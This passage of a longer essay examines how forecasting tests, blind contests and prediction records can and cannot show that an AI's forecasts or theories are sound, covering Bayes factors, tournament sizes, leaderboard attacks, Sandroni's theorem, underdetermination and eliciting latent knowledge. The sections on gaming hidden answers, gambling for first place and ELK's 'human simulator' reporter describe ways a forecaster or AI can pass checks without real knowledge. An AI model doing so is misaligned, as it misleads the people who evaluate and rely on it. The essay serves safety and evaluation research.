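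A sufficiently detailed plan could solve part of this problem, because a different laboratory could carry it out. Few plans are detailed enough at present. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues assessed whether someone else could properly run the 300 psychology studies in their sample from the registered information, and found that the plans often lacked the necessary details. An AI could probably write far more complete instructions than most researchers do. If an independent laboratory followed them, the AI would no longer control the data, but it would still influence which experiment the laboratory ran.

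## How many predictions does a verdict need, and can an ignorant forecaster pass?

The organisers of a blind contest, a forecasting tournament or a series of preregistered experiments have to compare predictions with outcomes and decide whether the predictor knew something or was lucky. When a theory gives only probabilities, this can take hundreds or thousands of outcomes. Even a very large number may not be enough, because someone who understands the test but knows nothing about the subject can sometimes produce forecasts that pass it.

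### Turning scores into odds

Bayes' theorem provides a way to compare two forecasters, A and B. The Bayes factor is the probability A gave to what happened, divided by the probability B gave to it. Multiplying the initial odds of A against B by this factor gives the new odds.

Over a series of questions, a forecaster's probability for the whole series of outcomes is the product of the probabilities given to each outcome in turn. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which is the forecaster's total logarithmic score. So

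log of the Bayes factor = A's total log score − B's total log score.

In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), the statistician Philip Dawid called this way of judging a method by its successive forecasts "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". Each forecast may use all earlier outcomes but not the one it predicts. In *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, Dawid and Musio (2014) show that, under reasonable conditions, if one of two forecasters gives the true probabilities, that forecaster will eventually have the better total score.

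The wait can be long. Take a forecaster who gives every event 70% and another who gives 60%, and suppose that 70% is right. Whenever an event happens, the odds in favour of the better forecaster grow by a factor of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Whenever one doesn't, they shrink by a factor of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216 per question.

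Moving from even odds to odds of 100 to 1 takes about 213 questions, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605 and 4.605/0.0216 ≈ 213.

The 213 questions are enough only on average. After that many, the worse forecaster still has about a 6% chance of being ahead, and the organisers would need about 475 questions for a 90% chance of odds of at least 100 to 1. Larger disagreements take fewer questions to settle. If one forecaster says 90%, the other says 60% and 90% is right, about 20 questions are enough on average.

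The organisers may check the odds after every question and stop whenever they like. If one forecaster's probabilities are right, the chance that the odds ever reach 100 to 1 in the other's favour is at most 1 in 100, however long the tournament runs. *Bayes factors and martingales* (2011) describes the general property of such ratios that guarantees this limit. Ordinary significance tests lack this guarantee, which is why the simulated researcher who kept testing until a result was significant got so many false positives.

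### How many questions a tournament needs

Many studies test instead whether the average gap between two Brier scores is larger than chance would produce. The number of questions this takes is roughly

N = (2.8 × s/d)²,

where d is the true average gap and s is the standard deviation of the gap from one question to the next. The factor of 2.8 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If d is 0.01 and s is 0.15, N is 42², or about 1,760 independent questions. In the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, bots and professionals shared only 99.

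Differences between AI forecasters are often about this small. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training a language model with various scoring rules as the reward improved its Brier score by 0.013 to 0.021. With the same spread of 0.15, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 440 questions.

Researchers can easily underestimate how many predictions they need. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines whether language models' biases were spreading to human forecasters on Metaculus. With 179 questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it observed. The paper estimates that an 80% chance would require about 500 questions, but its own standard error implies about 1,300.

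A Metaculus employee simulated forecasting contests in *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*. One forecaster always gave the true probability, and the others strayed from it by varying amounts. Over 50 questions, the least accurate forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much random error, whose forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

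Organisers can learn more from each question by giving it to both forecasters, because its difficulty then largely cancels out. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question therefore makes a test considerably more powerful.

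A contest needs more questions when they are correlated. If 1,760 questions come in groups of 20, and the score gaps within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 600 independent questions.

### Winners and gamblers

These figures apply to forecasters whom the organisers chose to compare before seeing any results. When many people enter, some will have impressive records by luck. If 1,024 people guess ten coin flips, on average one of them gets all ten right.

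Now suppose one of the 1,024 entrants has real skill and calls 70% of flips correctly. This entrant has only a 2.8% chance of getting all ten right, so a perfect score almost certainly belongs to a guesser. A contest of 100 flips identifies skill much more reliably, because the skilled entrant will get about 70 right and there is only a 4% chance that any guesser does as well.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. With 1,024 entrants, the organisers could require odds 1,024 times as high. In the example of 70% against 60%, this raises the average number of questions from 213 to 534. They could also test the winner again on new questions, since a lucky guesser has only one chance in 1,024 of correctly calling another ten coin flips. To set the higher standard, the organisers need to know the number of entrants. If a company privately tries a thousand versions of its AI and enters only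 the best, all thousand should count, but the organisers see only one.

Selecting a winner also changes how people forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but a prize for first place doesn't. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a football prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York. With a few games to go, MacKay made his forecasts more cautious to protect his lead. He then noticed that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which his head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along. Someone who is behind has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate their forecasts. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first game and making any bonus proportional to the score rather than dependent on passing a threshold.

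Gambling works best when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 who faces questions about American politics and economics in 2025, when many of the answers depend on the coming presidential election. Suppose each of two parties has a 50% chance of winning, and each event in the questions has an 80% chance of happening if the first party wins and a 20% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler assumes the first party will win and gives every event 80%. The gambler's expected score is 0.16 if the guess is right and 0.52 if it is wrong.

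The gambler's average score is worse, at 0.34 against 0.25, but the gambler has about an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. If a second gambler backs the other party, one of the two will almost certainly finish ahead of the honest forecaster. Adding more questions about the same year would make this more certain, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own major uncertainties. They say it is unclear whether current language models gamble this way. At least one human has, since the winner of a 2022 contest said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of coming first.

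### Hidden answers that wear out

Writing new questions takes time and money, so organisers often reuse a hidden set of answers. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. They can learn a little about the hidden answers from each score, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant who knows nothing about the subject can exploit this.

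The entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score better than half. The final entry uses the majority answer from the kept sets for each question. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, 1,000 random submissions should produce an entry that scores about 61%, although it would still score 50% on new questions. The false gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers.

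Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. An entrant can clear the margin only a limited number of times, so they learn much less from the scores. The limit on the error now grows roughly as the cube root of log(k)/n, so going from a thousand submissions to a million raises it by only about a quarter.

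This guarantee holds however clever the entrant is, which makes it attractive for testing AI, but it allows large errors in small tests. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 submissions, the formula allows an error of about 22 percentage points. The Ladder's error was much smaller in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, but later work found weaknesses. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder may still be vulnerable to an entrant with many accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack, which uses the scores the Ladder reveals, and proposes replacing those scores with randomised estimates.

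Reusing test data does not always cause much overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little in a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, where 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. CASP avoids the risk by withholding all scores until predictions close and using new targets in each round.

### Calibration without knowledge

An ignorant forecaster can also pass some tests without luck, gambling or reused answers. The best-known example is calibration, which takes no skill if the base rate is known, as with the 100 cardinals. When dry and wet days alternate, for example, a forecaster can be calibrated by always giving rain a 50% chance. Calibration tests do still expose poor forecasters who don't try to game them. Philip Tetlock found that optimists about markets and world politics gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% of them came true.

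In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a much stronger result, which they explain in their 2011 survey of the field, *Calibration*. A person who knows nothing about the weather can follow a randomised rule that will almost certainly become well calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

The random element is essential. With a fixed rule, the weather could turn out dry whenever the rule gave rain more than a 50% chance and wet whenever it didn't, so the forecasts would stay badly calibrated forever. Varying the forecasts slightly at random avoids this.

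Testers can make a calibration test harder to pass by checking calibration separately on chosen days, such as even-numbered days or days after rain. With the alternating weather, this would catch the forecaster who always says 50%. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out.

### Why a test that passes the truth also passes ignorance

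In the same year, the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. His theorem covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and is very likely to pass a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, whatever they are. If such a forecaster has at least a 95% chance of passing, there is a way of choosing forecasts at random that gives someone with no knowledge at least a 95% chance too, whatever the outcomes.

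The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wins by passing, and an imaginary opponent called Nature, who chooses the outcomes. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy first. The strategy may be random, such as tossing a coin to decide Monday's weather and then giving Tuesday the same weather. The forecaster can't know how the coin will land, but can work out the true probability of rain for each day. Reporting those probabilities gives at least a 95% chance of passing, because the test is required to pass true probabilities at least that often.

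If the order is reversed, the forecaster has to choose a strategy first, and Nature responds with the worst possible outcomes. According to the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, the order makes no difference in a game like this, as long as both sides may randomise. So if the forecaster can win 95% of the time after hearing Nature's strategy, whatever that strategy is, the forecaster also has a random strategy that wins 95% of the time without hearing Nature's first. The forecaster can use it while knowing nothing about the weather.

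Keeping the test secret does not help. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones, and the theorem also applies to the mixture.

Requiring a bold theory may not stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that observations could refute it. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2011) examines a tester, Alice, who pays an expert, Bob, for such a theory and fines him if the data refute it. In the simplest example, someone will draw a ball from an urn, and Bob has to name a colour that can't come up. If there are 20 possible colours and he picks one at random, the draw has at most a 5% chance of refuting him, whatever is in the urn.

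The same trick works for an endless series of observations. Bob could randomly pick one string of 10 heads and tails, one of 11, one of 12, and so on forever. His theory is that the first 10 tosses of a coin won't match the first string, the next 11 won't match the second, and so on. The theory always rules out something not yet observed, so it always meets Popper's requirement. But the chance that the tosses ever refute it is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + ..., or about 0.2%.

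Olszewski and Sandroni prove that Alice does no better by paying Bob when the data support his theory. But they find one kind of contract that works in principle. Alice pays a small fee at the start and fines Bob if the outcomes fall into a set to which his theory gave a very low probability. She can choose the sets so that no random choice of theories protects an ignorant Bob against every possible series of outcomes. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply because the test has no fixed end. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes another test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, which also needs an unlimited series of outcomes. Foster and Vohra note that such open-ended tests can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

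*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023), a reply to Olszewski and Sandroni, questions their picture of experts as people who simply know the true probabilities. Real experts know the current state of their field and can do research to learn more. The paper argues that if experts can improve their knowledge this way, requiring falsifiable theories can again separate them from impostors.

### Comparing rivals

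The most practical way around Sandroni's theorem is to compare forecasters with each other. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that can be read as a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities two forecasters gave to the outcomes. If one forecaster gives the true probabilities, the other has at most a 1% chance of ever being favored by 100 to 1. An ignorant forecaster can avoid falling far behind an expert only by staying close to the expert's forecasts, which is impossible without knowing those forecasts or the true probabilities.

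Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. On days when one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and another gives 70%, it can't rain both 30% and 70% of the time, so at least one of them must fail if there are enough such days.

Both tests assume that one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of them does, they can all independently produce false forecasts that pass. The forecasters must also be unable to predict each other. If one knows exactly how the other works, the comparison becomes an ordinary known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again. Two copies of the same AI would therefore be a poor choice for these tests.

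### Restricting the theories

Testers can also limit the kinds of theory they accept. Suppose they know that a process behaves like a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. They ask the forecaster to state the bias before 400 tosses and pass anyone who comes within 5 percentage points of the observed share of heads. A forecaster who knows the bias will pass at least 95% of the time, while one who picks a number at random between 0% and 100% will pass about 10% of the time.

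The minimax argument fails here. If Nature announces that it will choose at random between a 30% coin and a 70% coin, the honest answer is "30% or 70%, with equal probability". The rules don't allow that answer, so even a forecaster who has heard Nature's strategy can't be confident of passing. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows more generally that an ignorant forecaster can always avoid rejection if forecasters may announce any opinion, but that some tests can't be manipulated under suitable restrictions on the opinions.

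However, the test rejects a correct theory outside the permitted class, so the testers have to know something about the subject beforehand. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues tried to assume very little. They require that a forecaster can learn the pattern from data and will eventually have learned enough that new data matter little. The forecaster has to name a date by which this will have happened, and the test then checks predictions of long-run frequencies. Even this may be too much to assume about a field that only an AI understands.

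### Tests that are hard to compute

The random strategy in Sandroni's theorem always exists, but it may take an enormous amount of computing to find. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, use this to design tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass in practice. In one test, the tester reads the outcomes as a code. If they encode a number followed by its prime factors, the test fails any forecaster who had seen the number but gave the correct factors only a tiny probability.

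A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, because events with tiny true probabilities rarely happen. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the correct factors of any number a reasonable probability. Anyone could then use those forecasts to factor large numbers, and computer scientists think an efficient program for this is unlikely to exist.

Fortnow and Vohra also show how to catch any forecasting program that runs within a given time limit. The tester simulates the program and at each step writes down an outcome that the program gives a probability of at most one half. After 20 steps, the program has given the whole sequence a probability of less than one in a million. If that sequence then occurs, the test fails every forecaster who gave it such a low probability.

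This method requires the tester to do more computing than the forecaster, so it is useless against an AI that has more computing power than its examiners. The factoring test takes little computing to run, but an AI that had found a fast way to factor numbers could pass it without knowing anything about the true probabilities. A stronger version relies on problems that are thought to be much harder, which even a very capable AI might be unable to solve. However, both methods catch an ignorant forecaster only if one of the special sequences occurs, and real weather is very unlikely to encode the factors of a large number. Foster and Vohra draw a more modest lesson, that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, which would apply to a superhuman AI taking a test designed by people.

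### How far the theorems reach

Sandroni's theorem applies only to tests that must pass any correct set of probabilities, including a correct statement that the outcome is unpredictable. CASP is not such a test. If a protein were equally likely to take any of a million very different shapes, an entrant who knew this would still get a terrible score. The organisers can accept this because most of their targets have a fairly definite shape. In return, nobody can pass by randomising, because there are far too many possible shapes.

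A tournament that requires forecasters to beat the market price also fails some people who know the truth, because even the best possible forecaster can only match a price that is already accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an ignorant forecaster could beat the market, and a forecaster who beats it on enough independent questions has shown real knowledge.

What an AI must do to prove itself therefore depends on what its theory predicts. If the theory gives only probabilities for events that nobody understands, a good record means little unless the test includes a rival or restricts the theories allowed. An exact prediction needs much less support. For example, if the theory gives the first four digits of an unmeasured quantity, and nothing already known narrows them down, a guesser has about one chance in 10,000 of matching the measurement.

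## Does a record of correct predictions show that the theory behind them is true?

A run of correct blind predictions is evidence that the method behind them is reliable, as Maher argued with his coin-flipping example, but it doesn't necessarily support the theory that the predictor offers to explain them. Suppose a sailor forecasts storms from an ache in his knee and says that the god of the sea is warning him. If storms keep arriving on the days he names, his knee is useful for forecasting, perhaps because it responds to falling air pressure, but his success is hardly evidence for the god.

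### AlphaFold without a theory of folding

AlphaFold2 reliably predicts the coordinates of a protein's atoms, but it provides no theory of why the chain folds that way.

In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the 2020 contest, describe an unusually clean test of AlphaFold2. During the contest, a fellow assessor remarked that the anonymous group 427, later revealed to be AlphaFold2, was either close to solving the folding problem or cheating. Lupas's team had X-ray data on a receptor from a microbe, but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure from them. They entered the receptor as a target because its structure was unknown, so no group could cheat by looking it up. AlphaFold2's model was accurate enough to serve as a starting point for interpreting the X-ray data, and the team then solved the structure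 easily.

Lupas and colleagues say that AlphaFold2 has solved the protein folding problem if the problem is to find a protein's shape from its sequence, at least for most proteins that fold and when the program can consult the databases. They dismiss as semantics the objection that a solution requires understanding. But they say it has not solved the problem if that includes the path the chain takes as it folds, or how the shape changes when conditions change or another molecule binds to the protein.

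The objection matters to anyone who hopes to infer a theory from a score. Some biochemists have proposed that short stretches of the protein chain take shape first and then pack together, while others have proposed that the whole chain first collapses into a loose ball. CASP scores only the finished shape. If two programs, one built on each idea, produced the same coordinates for every target, they would tie in every round, and their scores would not support one account of folding over the other.

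### When two theories get the same score

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which theory is true. The argument has four premises:

1. A contest scores a theory only on its predictions for the questions asked.
2. For any theory, there is another that makes the same predictions for those questions but contradicts it about something else.
3. Theories that make the same predictions get the same score.
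4. If two theories get the same score, the score is no reason to prefer either.

It follows that a perfect record can't by itself show that a theory is true, however long the contest runs.

Rival theories that fit the same observations are easy to make up, which supports the claim that one always exists. For example, one could add to Newton's law of gravity that the force will vanish in the year 3000. This modified law fits every observation so far exactly as well as Newton's does. People reject it because they judge it arbitrary, and that judgement doesn't come from how well its predictions have scored.

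Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. If two theories give every outcome the same probability, the Bayes factor between them is 1, so the results don't change their relative odds. A good record can still eliminate other theories that predicted badly. But if the two theories were equally probable at the start, neither can become more than 50% probable.

The usual reply is that testers can choose questions on which the rival theories disagree. In *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, Negro (2024) mentions two rules for how light bends when it passes from one substance into another, Snell's law and an older rule of Ptolemy's, which are too similar to distinguish with rough measurements. For light entering water at up to 70 degrees from the perpendicular, the two rules differ by less than 0.7 degrees. At 80 degrees, Ptolemy's rule gives 50 degrees and Snell's about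 47.6. If a contest accepts any answer within one degree of the true angle, both rules pass every question up to 70 degrees, however many there are, but Ptolemy's fails a question at 80.

The same thing happens when forecasts are probabilities. Suppose people think theory B is four times as likely to be true as theory A. After a thousand questions on which the theories give the same probabilities, the odds of A to B are still 1 to 4. If A then gives an event a 90% chance, B gives it 10%, and the event happens, the odds move to 9 to 4 in A's favour. A second such result makes them about 20 to 1.

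The eclipse measurements of 1919 were a test of this kind. Einstein's theory and Newton's predict nearly the same positions for most planets, but Einstein's predicts that starlight grazing the Sun is deflected by 1.75 arcseconds, and Newton's predicts 0.87. According to Negro, one expedition measured 1.98, give or take 0.18, and the other 1.61, give or take 0.45. The first result differs from Newton's figure by about six times its margin of error, but the second differs by less than twice its margin, so it would have been weak evidence on its own.

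Some philosophers define a novel prediction as one that the best rival theory does not also make, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Alan Musgrave. By this definition, Mercury's orbit was novel evidence for Einstein's theory, because it did not follow from Newton's.

However, testers can only choose such questions for rivals that somebody has thought of. A third theory of gravity that also implied 1.75 arcseconds would have passed the eclipse test. And some rival theories imply all the same observations. Newton believed that the centre of the solar system was at rest in absolute space. His laws would imply the same observations if the whole system were drifting at a constant speed, so no experiment could have shown that the centre was at rest.

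Human scientists can judge a theory by its predictions because they can usually list its serious rivals and say which of them are far-fetched. If the theory comes from a superhuman AI, people may be unable to list the rivals or tell which are far-fetched.

### A contest between theories of consciousness

Even experts on rival theories can find it hard to choose a question that distinguishes between them. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of opposing theories design a test together, usually with neutral researchers who carry it out. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example, organised by the Cogitate Consortium.

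According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and the theory's supporters locate it mainly towards the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions, the pass and fail criteria, and how to interpret each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, a few months before the consortium announced its results.

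The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button when they saw certain targets. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and recorded the magnetic fields from the brains of another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG). The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For fMRI and MEG, they refined the analysis on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

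| What the researchers measured | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Mainly the back of the brain, with nothing added by the front | The prefrontal cortex too | Both regions revealed the kind of image, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| How long the activity lasts | At the back, for as long as the image is visible | In the prefrontal cortex, one burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Lasting activity at some sites at the back; in the prefrontal cortex, a burst at the start but not at the end |
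| Which regions synchronise | Regions at the back, for as long as the image is visible | The prefrontal cortex and visual regions, briefly | Neither, by the preregistered measure |

The missing burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found it at ten sites elsewhere, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Its prediction about duration held, but only 25 of 657 electrodes in that region tracked how long the image lasted, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second.

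When the preregistered measure of synchrony showed nothing that either theory predicted, the researchers tried another. The second measure showed brief links between the prefrontal cortex and visual regions, as workspace theory predicts. The researchers labelled this analysis exploratory, and it deserves less weight because preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a new measure after seeing the first one fail.

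Both sides published responses alongside the results. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing in defense of integrated information theory, took the activity at the back of the brain as support for the theory. They suggested that the test of synchrony might have failed because it had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also pointed out that the researchers had relaxed the preregistered rule for selecting electrodes, so the test included sites that were less relevant to the theory.

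Stanislas Dehaene, defending workspace theory, stressed the prefrontal burst when each image appeared, which occurred even when the image was irrelevant to the task. He thought that participants had probably noticed each image and then let their minds wander before it vanished, in which case the theory would not predict a second burst. He also doubted that they were ever aware of which way the images faced. A later defence, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, adds that the experiment could not test the theory's central claims about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every image was clearly visible.

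These replies may be correct, but both sides had approved the experiment beforehand. The dispute is an example of a problem named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A prediction follows from a theory only with extra assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

How much a failure damages the theory depends on how sure people were of the assumptions. Suppose they give the core of a theory a 60% chance of being true, and the prediction also requires that participants stay aware of each image until it vanishes. If they are 95% sure of that assumption, a failed prediction reduces the core's probability to about 7%. If they are only 60% sure of it, the core's probability falls to 37.5%. (This treats the core and the assumption as independent, and a failure as equally likely whenever at least one of them is false.)

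Negro draws on Lakatos to argue that scientists may reasonably keep a theory's core and change an assumption, as long as the revised theory makes new predictions and some of them come true. Dehaene's reply offers one new prediction, that the second burst might appear if the image disappeared behind a screen, so that participants had a reason to notice. A superhuman AI would probably be better than any scientist at finding a plausible assumption to blame for a failed prediction, so Lakatos's demand for new predictions would matter even more.

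Other critics, including the psychologist Joel Snyder, argued that theories besides these two could have generated the same predictions (The New York Times, 2025). Ferrante and colleagues accept much of this. For example, some theories that explain consciousness by the brain's representations of its own states also predict that the prefrontal cortex holds the content of what a person sees. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) conclude that such an experiment can count against a whole class of predictions without distinguishing between the theories that make them.

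The predictions also concerned the proposed location of each theory's mechanism in the brain, not the mechanism itself. A commentary by a consciousness researcher, Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), calls this a necessary compromise to make the theories comparable. So even if one theory had passed every test, its success would have been little evidence for its mathematics. The failed predictions were more informative, because they count against every theory that makes them.

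Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence. The contest continues in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, where Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan experiments on monkeys and mice that also interfere with brain activity. Interfering with a region could show whether it is necessary for consciousness or merely active at the same time.

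### Knowledge that the stated theory leaves out

The predictions in the Cogitate experiment came from the theories being tested, with some help from the theories' supporters. But an AI, like the sailor, might get its forecasts from one source and its explanation from another.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates this with a world that has machine learning but has not discovered Newton's laws. Engineers there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it learns to predict them far ahead. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, but they can't read that from the billions of numbers inside the model. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls such knowledge inaccessible information. A model may learn it because it helps with predictions, but people can't easily train the model to report it because they can't check it directly.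 For example, they can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking.

The engineers could also train the model to describe the cause of the motion. They can check its predicted positions against the sky and reward it for accuracy. But they don't know the true law, so they can reward the description only for being short and plausible, which teaches the model to write what people find plausible. It might write, as Descartes did, that whirlpools of invisible fluid carry the planets round the Sun. Its forecasts would be just as accurate as before, so it would get full marks in a contest that scored only the forecasts.

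One reader of the post doubted that such a model would have learned Newton's laws at all, since ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without them. If so, the engineers are worse off, because the model might contain something like Ptolemy's circles, and even a perfectly accurate description of its workings would then be a false theory.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. If someone tampers with a camera so that it shows happy people whatever is really happening, the model may have to represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but the predicted picture doesn't reveal it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the model represents.

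*Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts two things a reporter might learn to do. It might translate the model's knowledge into human terms, which is what people want. Or it might become a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the same observations and gives that as its answer. Scientific theories from a human simulator would seem convincing to human reviewers because they would follow the reviewers' own reasoning. They would also be wrong wherever human scientists would be, which is where a superhuman AI was supposed to help.

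People have found it hard to design a reward that only the translator can earn. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the model's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that fit the observations. Its answers then vary as much as the reward requires without being any more truthful.

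### Deriving the predictions from the theory alone

One remedy is to have the AI write down its theory, and then have someone who has not seen its forecasts derive predictions from the text alone. Someone given the whirlpool theory would be unable to work out even the approximate date of the next eclipse, however good the AI's own forecasts were. If the derived predictions are about as accurate as the AI's own, the text contains most of what the AI needed for those questions. If they are much less accurate, either the text leaves out something important or the AI does not use the theory at all.

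People may find it too difficult to derive predictions from the theory and give the task to a second AI. That AI might already know the subject and fill in whatever the theory lacks. The testers can measure this by also having it answer the questions with no theory and with a decoy, a version of the theory with a crucial part changed. Suppose its Brier score is 0.21 with no theory, 0.20 with the decoy and 0.09 with the real theory. Then the part they changed accounts for most of the improvement. If the decoy works as well as the real theory, the second AI is relying on something other than that part. The second AI should not be a copy of the first, since a copy might read into the text what the original left out.

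A long theory could also contain a table of answers hidden among its equations. The testers can prevent this by limiting the theory's length and choosing the questions only after the AI submits it.

The remedy also helps to show which parts of a theory its successful predictions support. Removing Newton's claim that the solar system is at rest changes none of his theory's predictions, so their success doesn't support that claim, but removing the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance eliminates nearly all of them. An AI's theory might contain many claims that its predictions don't depend on, and people who can't follow the reasoning could still find them by removing one claim at a time and repeating the derivation.

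This test can connect a good record to the theory as written, but it can't show that the theory is true, because underdetermination remains. Ptolemy's rule is false, but it would pass the test on every question up to 70 degrees, because anyone can derive the right answers from it.

### Does a good record carry over to other questions?

For many purposes, a false theory that always gives the right answer is good enough. Someone who never needs to know how light bends at angles beyond 70 degrees can safely use Ptolemy's rule. People run into trouble when they rely on a theory's record for a kind of question that the record did not include.

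Most records cover a narrower range of questions than their headlines suggest. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, based on the questions that had resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that these questions were mostly short-term or generated from datasets. The company's clients more often ask about unprecedented situations with little data.

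Conditional questions are a clear example of where forecasting skill did not carry over. They ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins the next election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports, from conversations with the institute's staff, that the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what conditional questions meant. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters in November 2026. The institute is preparing a better measurement.

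Testing conditional forecasts also takes many questions, because the organisers can score only the forecasts whose condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, they need about 4,400 questions to get the 440 scores required to detect a typical gap between two AI forecasters.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a choice would cause, which is usually what people want to know. Alexander gives the example of an opposition party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad on election day, and the opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is bad and a 20% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later, and a good one has a 10% chance. The correct conditional forecast is then a 58% chance of a bad economy a year later if the opposition wins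 and 22% if it loses, although the election result doesn't affect the economy.

A forecaster can correct for this by making separate forecasts for good and bad economies, then combining them using, in the example, the same chance of a bad economy next year whoever wins. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which are far too many for a person to work through but require little computation for an AI. The correction works only if the list includes every important factor that affects both the choice and the outcome, and Alexander knows of no study of how well it works in practice.

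Such a study is difficult because history happens only once. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what it causes. The real world is harder to forecast than a game. Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might still be similar in both, but nobody has yet shown this.

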